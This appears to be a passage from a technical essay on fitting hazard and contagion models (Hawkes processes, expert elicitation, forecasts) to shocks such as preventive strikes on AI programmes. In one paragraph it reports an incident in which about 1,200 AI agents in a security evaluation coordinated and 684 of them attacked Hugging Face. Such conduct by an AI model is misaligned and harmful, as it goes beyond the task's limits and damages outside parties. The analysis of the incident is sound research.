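Statisticians have fitted Hawkes processes to terrorist attacks, civil-war violence and company bankruptcies, all of which leave long records. The branching ratios from these fits are a poor guide to conflict over AI. After a terrorist attack, the next one often comes from the same group, which still has its members, weapons and plan, whereas a model of rival states requires an estimate of how often victims retaliate. Bankruptcies are a better match for one type of shock, financial panic, because a failed company leaves its suppliers unpaid and its lenders short of money. AI companies that depend on one another for chips, cloud contracts and investment could spread losses in the same way. But there are far fewer of these companies, and a few very large ones would dominate the result.

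Strikes on nuclear programmes give a small but more relevant sample. After the Osirak raid in 1981, Libya wanted to retaliate against Israel's nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested in helping. Iraq did fire missiles at the site, but only ten years later, during the Gulf War. After the 2007 raid, Syria bulldozed what was left of its reactor. If neither strike directly triggered another, the best estimate of the branching ratio is zero. But two parent events without offspring can't rule out a branching ratio of up to 1.5 at the 5% level, which is well into the explosive range. Iraq and Syria were also weaker than Israel, whereas China or the US would have many more ways to respond.

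Covert attacks seem more likely to set off further attacks. Horschig describes a tit-for-tat between Israel and Iran, in which Iran responded to interference with its nuclear programme by stepping up its targeting of Israeli intelligence cells in 2022. Seven of the 70 attacks in the data came in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, more than in any earlier two-year period and up from an average of about 1.6 every two years.

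Such a cluster could arise because one attack provoked another, because relations entered a worse regime, or because cheap drones made every attack easier. Some of the events are uncertain. The list includes cyberattacks on American laboratories and the 2022 deaths of two Iranian scientists who fell ill, which Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* calls alleged assassinations. Overall, Horschig finds only early signs of a major expansion in military action.

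The war of 2026 is the best recent example of one type of shock leading to others. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that Iran responded with drone and missile attacks on neighbouring Gulf states, including on some data centres, while shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Within about six weeks, the war had led to attacks on data centres, a cut in gas and helium supplies, and doubts about Gulf investment in AI. These links are off-diagonal entries in the contagion matrix, and they show that such a chain can start for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

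This episode gives two very different estimates of the memory time, depending on how the war is modelled. Iran attacked the Gulf states within weeks of the outbreak of war, but the war itself began eight months after the strikes of June 2025. The memory time is long if the war is treated as an offspring of those strikes, but only a few weeks if the strikes and the war are both treated as products of the same hostile regime.

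### Damage and recovery

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities delayed the target's programme only modestly on average. Wartime attacks did even less, because bombers often missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany and set production back by a few months. In 1991, some Iraqi facilities survived the Gulf War because the US didn't know about them.

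The attacks that worked best came long before the programme posed an imminent threat. If early attacks cause longer delays, a model should let the setback $\Delta$ shrink as AI programmes grow and spread out, instead of treating it as a constant. Later attacks would then be more frequent but less damaging. The comparison probably holds for data centres, which companies can disperse. It is weaker for software, since a developer can keep copies of a model and its training code far from any building a rival might bomb.

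An attack can also make the victim try harder. Braut-Hegghammer cites evidence that Iraq intended the Osirak reactor for developing know-how, not for producing plutonium for weapons. After Israel destroyed the reactor, Iraq began a far more determined effort, and by 1991 it was close to building a bomb. A takeoff model could represent this as a setback followed by faster growth. Suppose an attack sets the victim back a year but prompts it to advance 20% faster from then on. The victim would catch up with its original path after five years and then move ahead of it.

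Some effects go the other way. After the Osirak raid, France refused to help Iraq rebuild. If a developer's data centres are attacked, investors and cloud companies might similarly prefer to build elsewhere.

The Iran war provides the first evidence from AI's own supply chain. Iran hit Gulf data centres belonging to Oracle and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and damaged AWS's badly enough to disrupt services. Epoch AI doesn't say how long the disruption lasted, which is the figure a modeller needs most. The sites weren't AI data centres, so the attacks wouldn't count as a shock under the first section's illustrative definition, which required the loss of 1% of a country's AI compute for 30 days. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a very large site under construction for OpenAI, but as of early April Epoch AI had reported only the threat.

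The Epoch AI analysis, written in April 2026 shortly after a two-week ceasefire, predicted that even a long closure of the strait probably wouldn't matter much for AI overall, mainly because profit margins are high. Electricity cost TSMC about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Chipmakers also need helium, and the Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's, but chipmakers can outbid most other buyers, and South Korea claimed to have enough in reserve to last through June.

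Planned data centres are more vulnerable than existing ones, because a 10–20% increase in total cost could be enough to cancel some projects. The war may also have reduced Gulf investment, which runs to tens of billions of dollars a year. But total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, so losing $50 billion would cut it by 5%.

These are tentative predictions made in the middle of a crisis, but they help set the scale of a regional shock. The Epoch AI author doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as in METR's model, and new chips keep arriving at the usual pace, suddenly losing 10% of it would undo about 40 days of growth, and losing half would undo almost nine months. A strike on TSMC would destroy much less existing compute than a strike on data centres but would stop most of the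 growth, so a model needs separate parameters for damage to the existing stock of chips and damage to the supply of new ones.

### Measuring capability and lead

Estimating how the hazard depends on AI progress also requires a measure of progress. Two public measures of capability are good candidates. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Neither is in OOM of effective compute, so the modeller has to convert them. Both cover only recent years, when no preventive attack on an AI programme has occurred, so even precise measures can't yet show how strongly such attacks depend on capability.

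The nuclear studies suggest another state variable: how many years away the rival thinks the leader's success is. Bas and Coe's results apply to it without a conversion into OOM. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, after allowing for outside factors, gave a 60% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030. A government that believed this and considered automated coding equivalent to a bomb would already place AI in the "close to success" group, which has the higher rate of attack. There is little sign that governments believe the forecast.

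Such beliefs can change quickly. From 2003 to early 2005, the US and Israel apparently thought Iran was within four years of a bomb. Then the US changed its estimate to 2010 at the earliest. Historians can reconstruct shifts like this because some intelligence estimates eventually become public. For AI, a modeller would have to rely on official statements, leaks and export-control decisions.

Public measures also miss systems that companies use internally before release. Suppose the best internal system is six months ahead of the best public one. With an exponential slope of 0.8 per OOM, a hazard based on public models is too low by a factor of 1.5 if AI advances at 1 OOM a year, and by a factor of 3.3 at 3 OOM a year. The fitted baseline would absorb most of this error if the delay and the pace of progress stayed constant, but not if progress accelerated or companies began to hold systems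 back for longer.

A common proxy for the leading country's lead is the gap in months between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can test both, but the gap may not match the one between countries, because China could keep strong models closed and an American company could release the best open one. The gap also differs between tasks, and a rival planning an attack may care only about a few, such as hacking or AI research. The AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead is closer to the quantity a hazard model requires, but it is based on judgement.

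### Incident counts

Databases of AI incidents seem to offer what the nuclear record lacks, namely large numbers of dated events. Most of these events, such as fraud with fake voices or harmful advice from chatbots, are nowhere near large enough to interrupt AI development. Their number also depends on much more than how dangerous AI is:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{risk per use} \times \text{share that someone reports}$$

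Suppose that in one year the use of AI triples, the risk per use falls by half, and journalists' growing interest doubles the share of incidents that get reported. The count of reported incidents triples, although each use has become safer. If the modeller regresses this count on capability, the estimated hazard function will be steep, but mostly because of greater use and more news coverage.

Dividing incident counts by use helps if there are good usage figures. Counting only incidents that are almost impossible to hide, such as a long outage of a major service, should make reporting more consistent, but it removes most of the data. The remaining data may still help with small accidents and cyberattacks, where more use probably creates more opportunities. It doesn't help with blockades or preventive strikes, because how often a government considers going to war doesn't depend on how many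 people use chatbots.

Counts of covert sabotage are too low by an unknown amount. Horschig's 70 attacks include only those that became public, and a sabotaged training run is harder to recognize than a bombed reactor because the damage can look like an ordinary bug. If developers get better at detecting sabotage, the recorded rate will rise even if attacks don't become more frequent.

| Parameter | Best source | Number of events | Main weakness |
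|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate of preventive attack | Fuhrmann and Kreps, plus the 2025 strikes on Iran | 3 peacetime strikes | Attackers were stronger than their targets |
| How often governments consider attacking | Fuhrmann | At least 7 pairs of countries that held back | Many deliberations stay secret |
| Rate of covert sabotage | Horschig | 70 attacks of all kinds | Some cases are only alleged, and others never come to light |
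| Sensitivity to progress | Bas and Coe | 22 episodes with very few attacks | Recoding one attack could reverse the result |
| Contagion between states | Reactions to the 1981 and 2007 raids | 2 strikes, neither with a direct reprisal | Compatible with a branching ratio above 1 |
| Memory time | Strikes on Iran in 2025 and the war of 2026 | 1 sequence | Contagion and a hostile regime look the same |
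| Size of the setback | Kreps and Fuhrmann | 16 attacks | Developers can copy software but not reactors |
| Recovery of the AI supply chain | Epoch AI | 1 war | A forecast during the crisis, without outage lengths |
| Effect of capability level on attacks | Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons | No attacks | Public measures miss unreleased systems |
| Effect of perceived lead on attacks | Gap between open-weight and closed models | No attacks | Not a measure of what governments believe |

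## Fitting the parameters and testing what the data can identify

A modeller can fit a hazard model to a record as short as three peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes, and the software will return an estimate for every parameter. Finding out which estimates reflect the data is harder. Some would become reliable with a few dozen more events, but others would stay uncertain even in a much longer record because two explanations predict almost the same events.

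### The likelihood of an event record

Fitting starts from the likelihood, which measures how probable the record is under given parameter values. For shocks at times $t_1, \dots, t_N$ in a period of length $T$, its logarithm is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \lambda(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$$

The first term is large if the hazard rate was high when shocks happened. The second term subtracts the cumulative hazard, so a model that predicts a high rate all the time scores badly. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that make $\ell$ as large as possible. For a constant rate, $\ell = N \log \lambda - \lambda T$, which is largest at $\lambda = N/T$, so three strikes in 85 years gave the earlier rate of 0.035 a year.

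A Hawkes process, in which each shock temporarily raises the rate of later ones, has no such formula, so a computer has to search for the maximum of the likelihood. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, use the fact that, at this maximum, the fitted baseline and contagion together account for exactly the number of events in the record. The fit only determines how those events are divided between the two. Filimonov and Sornette also warn that fits to short records tend to attribute too many events to the baseline, because some early events were triggered by events before the record began.

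### Assigning each shock a probable parent

The expectation-maximisation (EM) method finds the maximum by reconstructing the family tree. It starts from a guess at the parameters and calculates, for each shock $j$, the chance $p_{0j}$ that it came from outside and the chance $p_{ij}$ that an earlier shock $i$ triggered it:

$$p_{0j} = \frac{\mu}{\lambda(t_j)}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{(n/\tau)\, e^{-(t_j - t_i)/\tau}}{\lambda(t_j)}$$

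The new baseline $\mu$ is the expected number of outside shocks divided by $T$. The new branching ratio $n$ is the expected number of offspring divided by the number of parents. The two steps alternate until the estimates converge. A parent near the end of the record counts as a fraction, because some of its offspring may occur after the record ends. With a memory time of six months, a shock six months before the end counts as 0.63 of a parent.

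The war with Iran in 2026 began eight months after the strikes of June 2025. With the illustrative values used earlier for contagion (a baseline of 0.1 a year, a branching ratio of 0.5 and a memory time of six months), the chance that the strikes triggered the war is 72%. Shortening the memory time to one month lowers that chance to 2%. Most of the difficulty in fitting comes from the memory time. Sornette notes that when it is fixed, the likelihood has a single peak, so EM reaches the same $\mu$ and $n$ from any starting guess.

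Both methods need the date of each event. If a database gives only counts per week or month, the exact likelihood of a Hawkes process is intractable. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (Lambe, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network on simulated records with known parameters to estimate the parameters from the counts. The network's errors were about as small as those of the best existing approximation, which needs far more computing time. The method could be useful for AI incident databases with imprecise dates.

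### How well a few shocks can measure the effect of capability

Suppose the hazard rate is $a e^{bx}$, where $x$ is the capability level in OOM, and that shocks don't trigger one another. The standard error of the slope $b$ is then about

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the capability levels at which the shocks happened. This follows from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Once the modeller allows for not knowing $a$, the information about $b$ is $N s^2$.

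Nine shocks with a spread of 0.7 OOM give a standard error of $1/(0.7 \times 3) \approx 0.48$ for the slope. If the hazard doubles with every OOM, the slope is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, only about one and a half standard errors from zero. An estimate of 0.69 has a 95% interval from −0.24 to 1.63, so the effect of each OOM could be anywhere from reducing the rate by a fifth to multiplying it by five. Nine shocks are therefore too few to reliably distinguish this hazard from a flat one. If the hazard were flat, about 7% of such records would still give a slope of 0.69 or more.

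Detecting the doubling with 80% probability would take about 33 shocks, or nine shocks spread over almost twice the range of capability. Doubling the spread helps as much as quadrupling the number of shocks, so a record that covers large changes in AI capability is more useful than one with many events at similar levels.

The nuclear evidence has the same weakness. If Bas and Coe's threefold rise in attacks is based on one attack near success and two further from it, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 30.

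### Records with no shocks

If no shock happens in $T$ years, a constant rate above $3/T$ a year is unlikely at the 5% level, because the chance of seeing no shocks at a rate of $3/T$ is $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier limit of 0.6 a year for five tense years without a war came from this rule. Sornette uses the same reasoning to check a statistical test that gave no false alarms in 150 simulated records, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 2%.

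If rivals have had a reason to attack each other's AI programmes for four years and no attack is known, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 attacks a year, which means at most a 53% chance of an attack within a year.

Even this weak limit assumes a constant rate. If the hazard rises with capability, the rule only limits the cumulative hazard to 3, and most of that could have built up recently. With a slope of 0.8 and growth of 1 OOM a year, the rate today could be as high as 2.5 a year. Four years without an event are therefore weak evidence of a low current rate if the hazard is growing quickly.

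### A rising baseline looks like contagion

Suppose a developer suffers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cyberattacks in five successive years. The attackers have nothing to do with one another, but the developer is becoming a more attractive target. A quick way to estimate the branching ratio, which Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, analyses, uses the mean and variance of the counts in equal blocks of time:

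$$\hat n = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

For independent events at a constant rate, the mean and variance are equal on average, so the estimate is about zero. Contagion bunches events together and raises the variance, but a trend also raises it. Here the mean is 6.2 and the variance is 29.8, which gives an estimate of 0.54 even though no attack caused another.

Maximum likelihood goes wrong in the same way if the model has a constant baseline. The baseline is then too low for the busy periods, and the only way to account for the surplus events is to raise $n$. Filimonov and Sornette demonstrated how large the error can be by fitting such models to simulated records:

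| What produced the events | True $n$ | Fitted $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events at a rate that changes from day to day | 0 | Around 1 |
| Independent events whose recorded times are artificially bunched | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two periods with baselines that differ by 40% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two periods with different branching ratios | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |

For the first row, they took the number of price changes in S&P 500 futures on each trading day from 1998 to 2012 and simulated independent events at each day's average rate. The fitted ratio stayed close to 1 for almost the whole 14 years. They were responding to a claim that financial markets constantly operate on the edge of instability, and their simulation shows that ordinary variation in trading is enough to produce a ratio near 1. In the last row, the fitted ratio is higher than both true ratios because the fit treats the difference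 between the two periods as extra clustering.

The error in the second row could also occur with sabotage data. In the simulation, an exchange released its data once a second, and the analyst wrongly placed all the events in each release within a few milliseconds of each other. Similarly, if a security audit uncovered ten unrelated intrusions in one week, a modeller who used the dates of discovery would mistake them for a cascade.

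A constant branching ratio is also misleading when contagion is real but temporary. Sornette simulated records in which $n$ was 0.65 except during an episode of eight memory times, when it rose to 1.35. A fit with a constant ratio typically gave 0.96, although the average over time was 0.79. In 86% of the records, a test couldn't rule out a ratio of 1 or more. A ratio of 0.96 implies an average cluster of 25 events, compared with about three once the episode is over. A modeller who relied on the constant fit would wrongly conclude that the ratio is always close to 1, when it had only risen temporarily.

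### Telling contagion from an outside surge

The delays between events can distinguish a higher baseline from a higher branching ratio, even when both would produce the same curve for the total event rate. Baseline events arrive independently of earlier ones, even during a surge, whereas triggered events follow the events that caused them after a typical delay.

Sornette compares the explanations by fitting one model with a temporary change in $n$, one with a temporary change in the baseline, one with both and one with neither. He then picks the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is $-2\ell + k \log N$ for a model with $k$ parameters. In simulations of a fivefold surge in outside events, this method wrongly found a branching ratio above 1 in 0.5% of records, compared with 2.5% when he left out the models with a changing baseline. However, it detected only 71%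 of the real episodes of contagion instead of 78%. Having fewer false positives seems worth the missed episodes for AI, where an outside cause is almost always plausible.

These records contained hundreds of events. By Sornette's formula, a 50% chance of detecting an episode requires about 60 parent events if $n$ is 1.35 and about 2,000 if it is 1.05. If each shock triggers two others, the formula gives about ten, but it is only a rough guide for numbers that small. A short record of AI shocks could therefore be enough to detect an explosive cascade but not a mild one, so failing to find an episode would be poor evidence that $n$ had stayed below 1.

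The modeller also needs an accurate value for the memory time. When Sornette assumed one twice as long as the true value, the rate of false alarms during outside surges rose from 4% to 34%, because the fit assigned outside events to earlier parent events. Estimating the memory time from the same record removed this bias but left $n$ very uncertain.

The growth rate of activity during a crisis, $(n-1)/\tau$, is much easier to estimate than the branching ratio $n$ or the memory time $\tau$ separately. The growth rate can be estimated from how quickly the number of events rises, but in a dense burst each event has many possible parents, so the delays between parent and child events are hard to work out. A high branching ratio with a long memory time therefore fits about as well as a lower ratio with a short one. In one simulated record, the fitted $n was 1.71 instead of 1.28 and the fitted $\tau$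 was about 2.5 times too long, but both pairs of values gave a growth rate of 0.28.

The sign of the growth rate shows whether $n$ was above or below 1, which is often the most important question. But estimating how many later shocks a government would avoid by preventing one requires $n$ itself. In the MERS outbreak in South Korea, Sornette could estimate $n$ because epidemiologists had separately measured the delay between one infection and the next. For AI shocks, the nearest substitute for this delay is probably how long governments have taken to retaliate in the past.

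### Limits that longer records barely relax

States can hold grudges for decades. If the extra risk after a shock fades as a power law, some of the shocks it triggers arrive so late that they look like outside events. Herrera-Marín proves how much this slows learning. With a tail exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means a longer memory, the error of even the best estimator of $n$ shrinks in proportion to

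$$T^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$$

instead of the usual $T^{-1/2}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, halving the error takes a record 16 times as long, not four times. A kernel that fits the data better doesn't solve the problem, because $n$ also includes the slow tail, which the data hardly show.

When the branching ratio $n$ is close to 1, the quantity that matters is $1-n$, because the average cluster size is $1/(1-n)$. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) shows that the information about the relative size of $1-n$ depends on $N(1-n)^2$, where $N$ is the number of events. A million events with a fitted $n$ of 0.999 give a value of 1, which is too low to estimate $1-n$ even roughly.

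Ten shocks with a fitted $n$ of 0.9 give a value of 0.1. Even 400 shocks would leave a standard error of at least 45% in $1-n$, and therefore in the average cluster size. The rate of outside events is easier to estimate because, in the long-memory case that the paper studies, its relative error shrinks to zero as the record grows, while the relative error in $1-n$ does not. A modeller could therefore know fairly well how often crises begin but have little idea how large they become.

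### When capability, spending and time rise together

AI capability has risen along with the number of users, investment, political attention and the calendar year. If shocks become more frequent, any of these could be the reason. Including them all in the hazard function multiplies the standard error of the slope by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in capability across shocks that the other variables account for. If that share is 95%, the standard error in the nine-shock example rises from 0.48 to 2.1, and the estimate is useless.

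Leaving the other variables out brings the standard error back down, but the slope then measures the combined effect of capability and everything that rises with it. That is acceptable for forecasts in which these trends continue together. It fails in the two cases takeoff modellers care most about: a pause, when capability stops rising but spending or political tension may not, and a sudden acceleration, when capability rises faster than the other variables.

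One remedy is to compare developers or countries on the same date. Given that a shock hit one of several developers, the chance that it hit developer $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{b x_k}}{\sum_j e^{b x_j}}$$

Anything that raises the risk equally for everyone on that date cancels out, including the calendar year and the general political mood. If the leader is 1 OOM ahead of its only rival and the hazard doubles with every OOM, the leader should suffer two thirds of the shocks. Nine shocks would again be too few to show this, because even if both faced equal risk, the leader would suffer at least six of the nine about 25% of the time. The leader may also attract attacks because it is larger, better known or based in a particular country. The method can't help with market panics, because they hit everyone at once.

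Another option is to compare the month before each major model release with the month after. Long-run trends in spending and public attention change little in two months, so a jump in shocks would point to the release. Twenty releases give only 1,200 days, or 3.3 years, of observation, so this works for frequent events such as hacking attempts but not for rare ones such as strikes. The comparison can also mislead because companies choose their release dates and might postpone a launch during a crisis, and because a rival's spies may know about the model long before it comes out.

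A flexible baseline avoids the need to list every cause. Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, let the baseline follow a smooth curve that can change quickly when there are many events. They applied this to price movements in Japanese stock index futures. On 28 April 2016, when the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged, a model whose baseline could change direction only about every two hours gave a branching ratio of 0.91. The flexible baseline gave 0.48, so nearly half of the apparent contagion was a reaction to the news.

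A baseline that is too flexible causes the opposite error. In one of Sornette's simulations, a baseline that could vary quickly followed an episode of contagion so closely that the estimated baseline rate during the episode was six times the true one. Omi and colleagues build the baseline curve from three basic shapes, plus about one more for every 50 events. With only ten AI shocks, their method would use three shapes, which can capture little more than a gradual trend.

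Modellers should test any model on simulated records as short as the real one. Omi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated sequences for each of two baseline shapes, and their method recovered the baseline and the branching ratio well. For AI, the most useful test is to simulate shocks with a rising baseline and no contagion, then fit the model to them and estimate contagion. If these estimates are often as high as the one from the real record, the real estimate is very weak evidence of contagion. The same simulations give reliable thresholds for statistical tests, since the usual thresholds assume long records.

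### Comparing complicated models with simple ones

BIC gives a rough idea of how much complexity a short record can support. With nine shocks, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 1.1, which means making the record three times as probable. The best-scoring model can still fit badly, so the modeller should also test it by rescaling time so that the fitted hazard rate is always 1. If the model is right, the gaps between shocks are then independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. When Omi and colleagues applied a test of this kind to 122 trading days, only the model with the flexible baseline passed. With only nine shocks, almost any reasonable model would pass.

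Whether contagion is worth including also depends on the time scale. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analyses 251 million alerts from an American university's intrusion detection system. In a 1% sample, a Hawkes process fitted better than models without self-excitation. In the full data, the estimated self-excitation was considerably smaller, and a smoothly varying rate fitted about as well as the Hawkes process. The sample result is odd, because randomly removing 99% of alerts should remove at least one alert from most pairs in which one triggered the other.

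Their comparison of time scales is more convincing. Self-excitation was strongest when they grouped the alerts into intervals of one or two minutes, and it weakened quickly as the intervals lengthened to 15 minutes. The weakening is partly automatic, since a long interval puts parents and offspring in the same count. But it also means that a takeoff model with monthly steps can probably treat a burst of related intrusions as one event and leave out the contagion within it.

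*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) tests a model on an actual AI incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation coordinated on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model is a mean-field game, in which each agent responds to the state of the whole group instead of to particular other agents. It used the agents' actual arrival and departure times and had five free parameters. Its typical error in the cumulative share of agents that had attacked was 0.054. A plain S-shaped curve with three parameters and no theory of behaviour had a lower error of 0.043.

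The five parameters were also poorly identified. The predicted share of attackers moved only from 54% to 56% when one parameter, the agents' assumed belief about how strictly their work would be checked, was changed by a factor of 20 and another was adjusted to compensate. The fit to the timing became somewhat worse.

Later versions did beat the curve, with an error as low as 0.020, after Graber gave the agents differing beliefs and supplied the dates of six technical discoveries that made attacking easier. A version in which the agents had no influence on one another did almost as well, at 0.021. In this account, the agents were reacting separately to the same public news, although the timing resembled contagion because most of the agents on the board had joined the attack within about a day. A Hawkes process with a constant baseline, fitted to the attack times alone, would probably still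 have shown strong self-excitation.

The model fits better but can't be used to forecast, because a few of the attacking agents made those discoveries and it can't predict when such discoveries will happen. Even so, a modeller with limited time would probably gain more from dating the leaks, discoveries and policy announcements that could set off AI shocks than from adding another contagion parameter.

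## Using expert judgement, forecasts and wargames where data are missing

A record of AI shocks covers only the capability levels that AI has already reached. Two hazard functions that agree up to today's level fit the record equally well, even if one stays flat over the next three orders of magnitude and the other rises tenfold. More years of data at today's level wouldn't change how much a modeller favours one over the other. Takeoff models are mostly about higher levels, so modellers have to use judgement for that part of the curve, and choosing an exponential by default is also a judgement.

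### Questions that yield parameters

Few experts could estimate a slope per OOM, but many could answer a conditional question, such as "If AI systems can do most of a leading lab's research by January 2029, what is the chance of a preventive attack within a year?" The modeller decides how many OOM above today's level that capability is and converts the expert's probability $p$ into a rate, which is $-\ln(1-p)$ per year if the rate is constant over the year.

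Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of an attack in a year at today's level and 20% in a year at +2 OOM. (All answers from experts in this section's calculations are illustrative.) For the hazard function $ae^{bx}$, this implies

$$a = -\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{-\ln 0.80}{-\ln 0.95} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.223}{0.051} \approx 0.74$$

so each OOM roughly doubles the rate.

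Testing whether an exponential is the right shape takes a third question, because an exponential can pass through any two such answers. Here the exponential predicts a 62% chance of an attack in a year at +4 OOM. If the expert says 35%, the curve is flattening and an S-curve would fit better.

The slope is sensitive to the smaller answer. It would be 1.0 if the expert had said 3% instead of 5%, and 0.49 if the expert had said 8%. People who round to the nearest 5% can't express these differences. Asking about ten years at today's level makes them easier to express, because 3% a year becomes 26% over ten years and 8% a year becomes 57%.

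The question must also specify how capability changes during the year. The calculation above assumes that it stays constant. If the expert instead imagines it growing by 1 OOM in the first case and 3 OOM in the second, the same two answers imply a slope of only 0.47, because much of the 20% comes from capability levels above +2 OOM.

The date in the question also matters, because an early date implies fast progress. Suppose the expert gives 20% if AI takes one year to reach +2 OOM and 12% if it takes four. If both paces continue through the following year, AI gains another 2 OOM in the fast case and only 0.5 OOM in the slow one. With a slope of 0.74, that difference is enough to explain the gap between the answers, so the gap need not mean that speed is dangerous in itself.

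### Combining judgement with a quiet record

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express a prior belief about a constant rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 20 years, its mean is $2/20 = 0.1$ shocks a year, and it carries as much weight as a record of two shocks in 20 years. Updating it takes only addition. After $N$ shocks in $T$ years, the mean is

$$\frac{2 + N}{20 + T}$$

Five years without a shock lower the mean to $2/25 = 0.08$. The 95% range narrows only a little, from 0.012–0.28 to 0.010–0.22. A single shock in those five years would have raised the mean to 0.12.

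As with the rule of three, quiet years count for less if the hazard has been rising. If the slope is 0.74, growth was 1 OOM in each of the five years and the prior is for the rate at today's level, the five quiet years count as only 1.3 years at today's level. The mean then falls to 0.094 instead of 0.08.

The five quiet years are slight evidence for a steep slope. If the modeller began by giving equal probability to a slope of 0.74 and a flat hazard, the record raises the probability of the steep slope to 58%, because a steep slope implies fewer shocks at the low capability levels of the past. If the prior instead describes the rate at the start of the five years, the record favours the flat hazard. The modeller therefore has to know which capability level the experts had in mind.

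### Existing forecasts

Most public forecasts of a relevant war concern Taiwan. On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2022) asked *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* In mid-November 2025, the forecast was 0.4% for 2026 and 10% for 2028. Forecasts on related questions put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. In 2026, the forecast on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* was 32%, but Manifold users bet play money.

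Lesser crises are much more likely than invasions. Improve the News' *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis* collects estimates of both. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations listed a crisis between China and Taiwan among events with at least a 50% chance in 2026. In April 2026, the betting site Polymarket gave a 2% chance of an invasion by the end of June.

None of these forecasts is conditional on AI progress. The blockade figures imply a rate of about 0.12 a year before 2030 and 0.14 a year from 2030 to 2035. Yet Metaculus has had a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system. If forecasters thought AI would sharply raise the risk of a blockade, the second rate should probably be much higher than the first. Perhaps they don't think so, but it seems just as likely that few of them considered AI when they answered.

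Forecasts of attacks on data centres depend heavily on how the question is worded. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89%, under rules that count some failed attacks. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* requires an explosion and stood at 7%, with only three traders. In another Manifold market, on airstrikes, traders argued over whether damage to a university computing centre in Tehran counted, because the damage occurred during a war with many other targets. A modeller can't use any of these numbers directly as the rate of preventive attacks.

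A few forecasts do mention AI progress. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave a 59% chance that, before 2030, a state will attack or threaten to attack another explicitly because of its AI advances. Threats are easy to make, so this is weak evidence about the chance of an attack. The market also had few traders.

The closest thing to a conditional forecast of war is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* An early group of 36 forecasters gave a median of 10%. By about November 2025 the figure was 8%, according to the page for a related question by will_aldred (2024). On another question by will_aldred (2024), forecasters gave a 30% chance that AGI will have undermined nuclear deterrence five years after it arrives.

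An 8% probability over five years is a rate of 0.017 a year, but the wording also seems to count wars that start before AGI. Estimating a slope would require a second, matching forecast conditional on five years without AGI.

### Wars that would happen anyway

US officials now think China is unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026). Their main reasons are that an anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations and that Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They expect the risk to rise if the governing party wins again. *Where There Is No Will* (Hõbepappel, 2026) similarly argues that purges have left China's military leadership in no state to launch an attack. Neither account gives AI as a reason.

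*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China may see a window of opportunity before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. This risk of war belongs in a part of the baseline rate that can change with the date but not with AI capability.

Leaving that part out distorts the slope. Suppose the expert with the 5% and 20% answers thinks that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from quarrels unrelated to AI. The rate is then

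$$\lambda = 0.041 + 0.010\,e^{1.43x}$$

This curve and the simple exponential fit both answers equally well, but at +4 OOM this curve gives 3.2 attacks a year and the exponential gives 0.97. The modeller should therefore ask directly how likely an attack would be in a world where AI didn't matter to either government, and should be wary of any estimate for levels far above the highest one the experts considered.

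A war that starts for other reasons can still affect the AI-related hazard. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes leaders realising the importance of AI during the fighting, which could lead to attacks on chip factories and data centres.

### Wargames with human players

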